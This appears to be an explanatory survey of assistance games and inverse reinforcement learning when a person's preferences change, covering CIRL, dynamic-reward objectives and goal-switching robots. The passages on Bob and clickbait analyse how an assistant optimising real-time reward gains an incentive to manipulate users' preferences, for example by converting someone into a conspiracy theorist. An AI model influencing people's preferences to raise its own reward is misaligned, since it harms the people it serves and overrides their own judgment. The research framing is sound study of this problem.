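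## 2016 to 2026: which reward an assistant should act on if the reward changes

A researcher who finds that a mouse wanted water for six seconds and home for the next fourteen can publish both reward maps. But an assistant, such as a kitchen robot or a program that orders someone's meals, infers a person's reward to act on it. If it infers two, it needs some way to choose which one to act on.

### One hidden preference

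An assistant built with ordinary IRL would adopt the person's reward as its own. A robot that watches a person in the morning and infers that they want coffee would then try to get coffee for itself. To avoid this, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) has the robot maximise the person's reward while it is still learning what that reward is.

They describe the situation as a game between a human and a robot. At each step both see the state $s_t$, both choose an action, and both receive the same reward:

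$$r_t = R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)$$

Only the human knows $\theta$. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of $\theta$ and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. The state changes from step to step, but $\theta$ keeps its initial value, and the definition lists it as a "static" parameter.

In this set-up, the robot needs no separate bonus for learning $\theta$, because knowing $\theta$ better lets it earn more of the shared reward. The human benefits from teaching the robot for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$. Their proof relies on the human's only private information, $\theta$, arriving at the start. If $\theta$ could change, the human would receive new private information at each change, and the proof would not apply as it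 stands.

In their main example, the human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over $\theta$ between 0 and 1.

Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a human who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would infer only that $\theta$ is below 0.5, act on its average estimate of 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, which is worth 0.02 less, a robot that expects this signal makes 50 of each, worth 50. The two plans have the same total value when $92(1-\theta) = 51$. The human should therefore make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, not only when it is exactly 0.5.

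Classical IRL would misread a human who chooses demonstrations to teach a robot, because it assumes that demonstrators pursue their reward as if nobody were watching. In simulated navigation tasks with 500 random rewards, a robot running maximum-entropy IRL did better after teaching demonstrations than after expert ones.

### When the preference moves

Later work has mostly kept $\theta$ static. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled these games to about $10^{400}$ possible values of $\theta$, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still draws $\theta$ once, together with the first state.

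Now suppose the human in the paperclip example has $\theta = 0.2$ on their own turn and $\theta = 0.8$ by the time the robot starts work, and the robot knows both numbers exactly.

| The robot makes | Worth at the earlier $\theta$ | Worth at the later $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90 staples | 72 | 18 |
| 50 of each | 50 | 50 |
| 90 paperclips | 18 | 72 |

Staples are best under the earlier preference, paperclips are best under the later one, and 50 of each is best when the two columns are added. The robot has nothing left to learn about the person but still has no reason to choose one row over another. A time-varying model such as dynamic IRL would not solve this, because its likelihood measures how well a sequence of rewards explains past choices and does not rank the rewards in the sequence.

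An assistant should probably act on the current preference when the choice is about office supplies. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a harder case. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. She made her first request for exactly this situation, much as someone might leave a bank card at home to avoid spending.

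*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of the game in which $\theta$ changes, and assumes that the assistant should act on the current $\theta$. In each round, the human sees a new $\theta^{(t)}$ and acts, the assistant responds to that action, and both earn a reward that depends on $\theta^{(t)}$. The paper compares its algorithms with the best fixed pair of rules in hindsight, one for turning preferences into human actions and one for turning human actions into the assistant's actions. The algorithms guarantee about 63% of the reward that this pair would earn, less a loss per round that shrinks towards zero. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

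Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assume that the whole sequence of preferences is fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot alter what the person will want. They prove that the guarantee fails without this assumption. Suppose there are three possible preferences, the human has two signals, and the pair scores a point when the assistant guesses the preference correctly. A fixed code for the two most common preferences scores in at least two thirds of the rounds. But if an opponent who has watched the play chooses the preferences, they can always pick one that the assistant will guess correctly at most half the time. The pair then falls behind the fixed code by an average of at least a sixth of a point per round, however long they play. Real people do not choose their preferences to defeat their assistants, so we can infer little from this proof about ordinary influence.

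### Eight objectives and a conspiracy theorist

In Carroll and colleagues' dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the transition probabilities are $\mathcal{T}(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$, so the assistant's action $a$ can change the person as well as the world. Here $\theta$ stands for anything in the person's mind that affects how they rate events, including beliefs and moods. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, which assigns a reward to every step, even those that happen while the person is in another state of mind.

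The larger-state argument does not cover this last feature. Adding $\theta$ to the state gives one rating per step, usually from the person as they are at that step. Carroll and colleagues point out that this either assumes an objective without justification or leaves the choice open.

In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns Bob to normal. His ratings depend on his state of mind:

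| Bob's state of mind | Assistant does nothing | Assistant shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the assistant maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each given at the time. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30. Showing conspiracy theories every time earns −100 from the natural Bob and then 100 twice from the influenced Bob, for a total of 100. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20 and showing conspiracy theories earns 0, so the assistant leaves Bob alone. For any period longer than two steps, the best policy is to convert Bob, although he objects when it starts.

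Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The last column gives the best policy when Bob starts in his natural state.

| Objective | Which reward rates each step | Best policy for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The one in force at that step | Convert him, if there are more than two steps |
| Final | The one in force at the end | Convert him |
| Initial | The one in force at the start | Do nothing |
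| Natural shifts | The one he would have had at that step without the assistant | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time | The one in force, but the assistant must not alter how his rewards evolve | Do nothing |
| Myopic | The one in force, ignoring all later steps | Do nothing |
| Privileged | One that the designer has picked | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | All of them, and none may rate the policy below doing nothing | Do nothing |

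Most of these objectives leave Bob alone, but the same rewards and transition probabilities also fit Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. Her assistant is a personal trainer that can nudge her to work out. She hates the nudge while she is tired, but once energised she is glad of it and wants more. The objectives that protect Bob from conspiracy theories also leave Diana on the couch. Any rule that uses only those quantities must treat the two cases alike, so perfect inference would not help someone who thinks Diana's trainer should act and Bob's assistant should not.

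Standard IRL comes closest to the initial-reward objective because it infers a reward from demonstrations and then optimises it. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) likewise reads Carroll and colleagues as implying that IRL and imitation favour the early preferences people reveal in demonstrations. This holds only if the person's goals stayed the same during the demonstrations. If they changed, as in the 20 choices between water and home, the single reward inferred from all the demonstrations may not match what the person wanted at any time.

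An assistant that serves the initial reward can still change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. The best policy under his initial reward is to motivate him until he becomes one. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and rates each step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, an assistant with the same objective would have kept him one.

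The real-time objective has a further problem if the rewards come from behaviour. Adding a constant to all the rewards in one state of mind never changes a choice made by someone who plans as if that state will last. Suppose we subtract 100 from both of the influenced Bob's ratings, which makes them −200 and 0. He still prefers conspiracy theories by the same margin, and his choices look the same. But converting him now earns −100 in total, however long it lasts, so the real-time objective favours leaving him alone. The answer depends on a number that his choices do not reveal. The initial-reward objective avoids this because it uses only one reward function. ParetoUD avoids it too, because it compares policies separately under each reward function:

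$$E_\pi\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \ \ge \ E_{\text{nothing}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Among the policies that pass this test, it picks one that no other policy can beat under some $\theta$ without doing worse under another. The test makes the assistant cautious, because it has to hold back if the person would object in any state of mind they could reach. For both Bob and Diana, the only policy that passes is to do nothing.

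Limiting how far ahead an assistant plans doesn't reliably prevent it from influencing a person's reward either. Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a real-time assistant with a long enough horizon will change a person's reward if the new one yields a higher average. But an assistant with a short horizon can also have an incentive to influence people. For example, clickbait brings the highest immediate reward, and only an assistant that plans further ahead accounts for the disillusionment it causes readers.

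### A fixed preference beneath the moods

One reply is that people's basic preferences hardly change. Someone who has just eaten breakfast may turn down another, but they like breakfast as much as before. An assistant that served this stable preference would not have to choose between what the person wants when hungry and what they want when full. Carroll and colleagues agree that fullness and new information should generally not count as changes of reward.

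In some cases the stable preference is easy to find. In the robotics study *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), participants described how they wanted a robot to handle kitchen utensils, and six gave nearly the same rule, that the robot should keep sharper utensils further from the person. A robot that saw one of them accept a spoon close by and push a knife away could infer two different rewards for distance, even though this one rule explains both choices.

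A person's preference may also be fixed while they are still learning how to satisfy it. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* that some methods can infer the reward of such a learner, and that in other cases no method can be guaranteed to do so.

The deeper preference is hard to identify when nobody knows which behaviour is the lapse. Perhaps Alice wants to be healthy and gives in to temptation at night, or perhaps she wants to enjoy her food and made her first request because of a passing scare. Both explanations assume one fixed preference and some kind of error, and with the right errors both fit the same orders. However, they imply opposite actions for her assistant.

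Carroll and colleagues see two ways to settle such cases, and doubt both. One is to model people's errors and correct for them, but Carroll and colleagues cite earlier results that learning a person's biases is impossible in general. The other is to ask the person under ideal conditions, when they are calm, impartial and fully informed, but nobody is in that state. Even if a researcher correctly identified a person's deeper preference, there could still be cases like Derek's, in which serving one reward pushes the person towards another.

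*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reports the same problem with people whose moral choices shifted over repeated sessions. In two groups, choices gradually came to depend on fewer features of each scenario. An assistant should arguably use these people's earlier choices if they had stopped weighing all the information, but their later ones if they had worked out what mattered to them. The shift in choices is the same in both cases, and the study concludes that alignment requires knowing what caused it.

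### Assistants that follow a changed mind

Little work from 2025 or 2026 infers a changing reward from a person's behaviour and then acts on it. PRISM inferred switching intentions from recordings of people steering a robot arm, but nobody used the result to help the operators. The switching models also leave out information an assistant would need. SWIRL's switching probability $\tau(j,s,k)$ depends on the place, but to avoid changing a person's goals, an assistant would need a model of how its own actions affect that probability.

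Even an assistant that simply serves the current goal may have to act before it can identify that goal. For the mouse that picked water, then home, then water, the third choice reversed the most likely explanation of the second. An assistant that had to act before the third choice would probably have served the wrong goal.

The closest study is *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), in which a robot cooks with a person who may switch recipes without saying so. The robot infers which of 30 recipes the person is making, rather than a general reward function. It tracks up to three subsets of the person's past actions, each of which could belong to a single recipe, and adds every new action to all of them. When none of the subsets fits a recipe any longer, the robot concludes that the goal has changed. It then discards old actions, starting with those that few recipes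 use, until the rest fit a recipe that also includes the latest action.

The robot also acts to find out more, preferring steps that help with many of the recipes still possible. No step can occur twice, so the person is left with steps that distinguish one recipe from another.

Ghose and colleagues tested this on all 870 ordered pairs of recipes, with simulated people who switched recipes once. They compared it with a method that uses a hidden Markov chain over goals and relies on a short history of actions. The new method settled on the right recipe sooner and wasted fewer steps, including when the simulated person made a mistake at one step in ten. In a test on a physical robot, one of the researchers switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the change when she or he put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender, and it fetched oatmeal next. This was a single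 demonstration by someone who knew the system. The method also needs a complete list of goals and strict turn-taking.

*PREFER* (2026) estimates a user's gradually drifting preference in software that summarises product reviews. When a simulated user's interest moved from one aspect of a product to another, the estimates followed with a lag. The software learns from feedback on its summaries, not from watching what the user does.

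Both systems serve the current preference, which is hard to fault when someone has given up on a smoothie. Ghose and colleagues' robot influences the person's next step but leaves the choice of recipe to them. Ghose and colleagues also cite robots built to steer people towards safer or more precise goals. If such a robot steers someone and then serves the preference it infers, it is partly serving a goal it chose itself, as Bob's assistant does.
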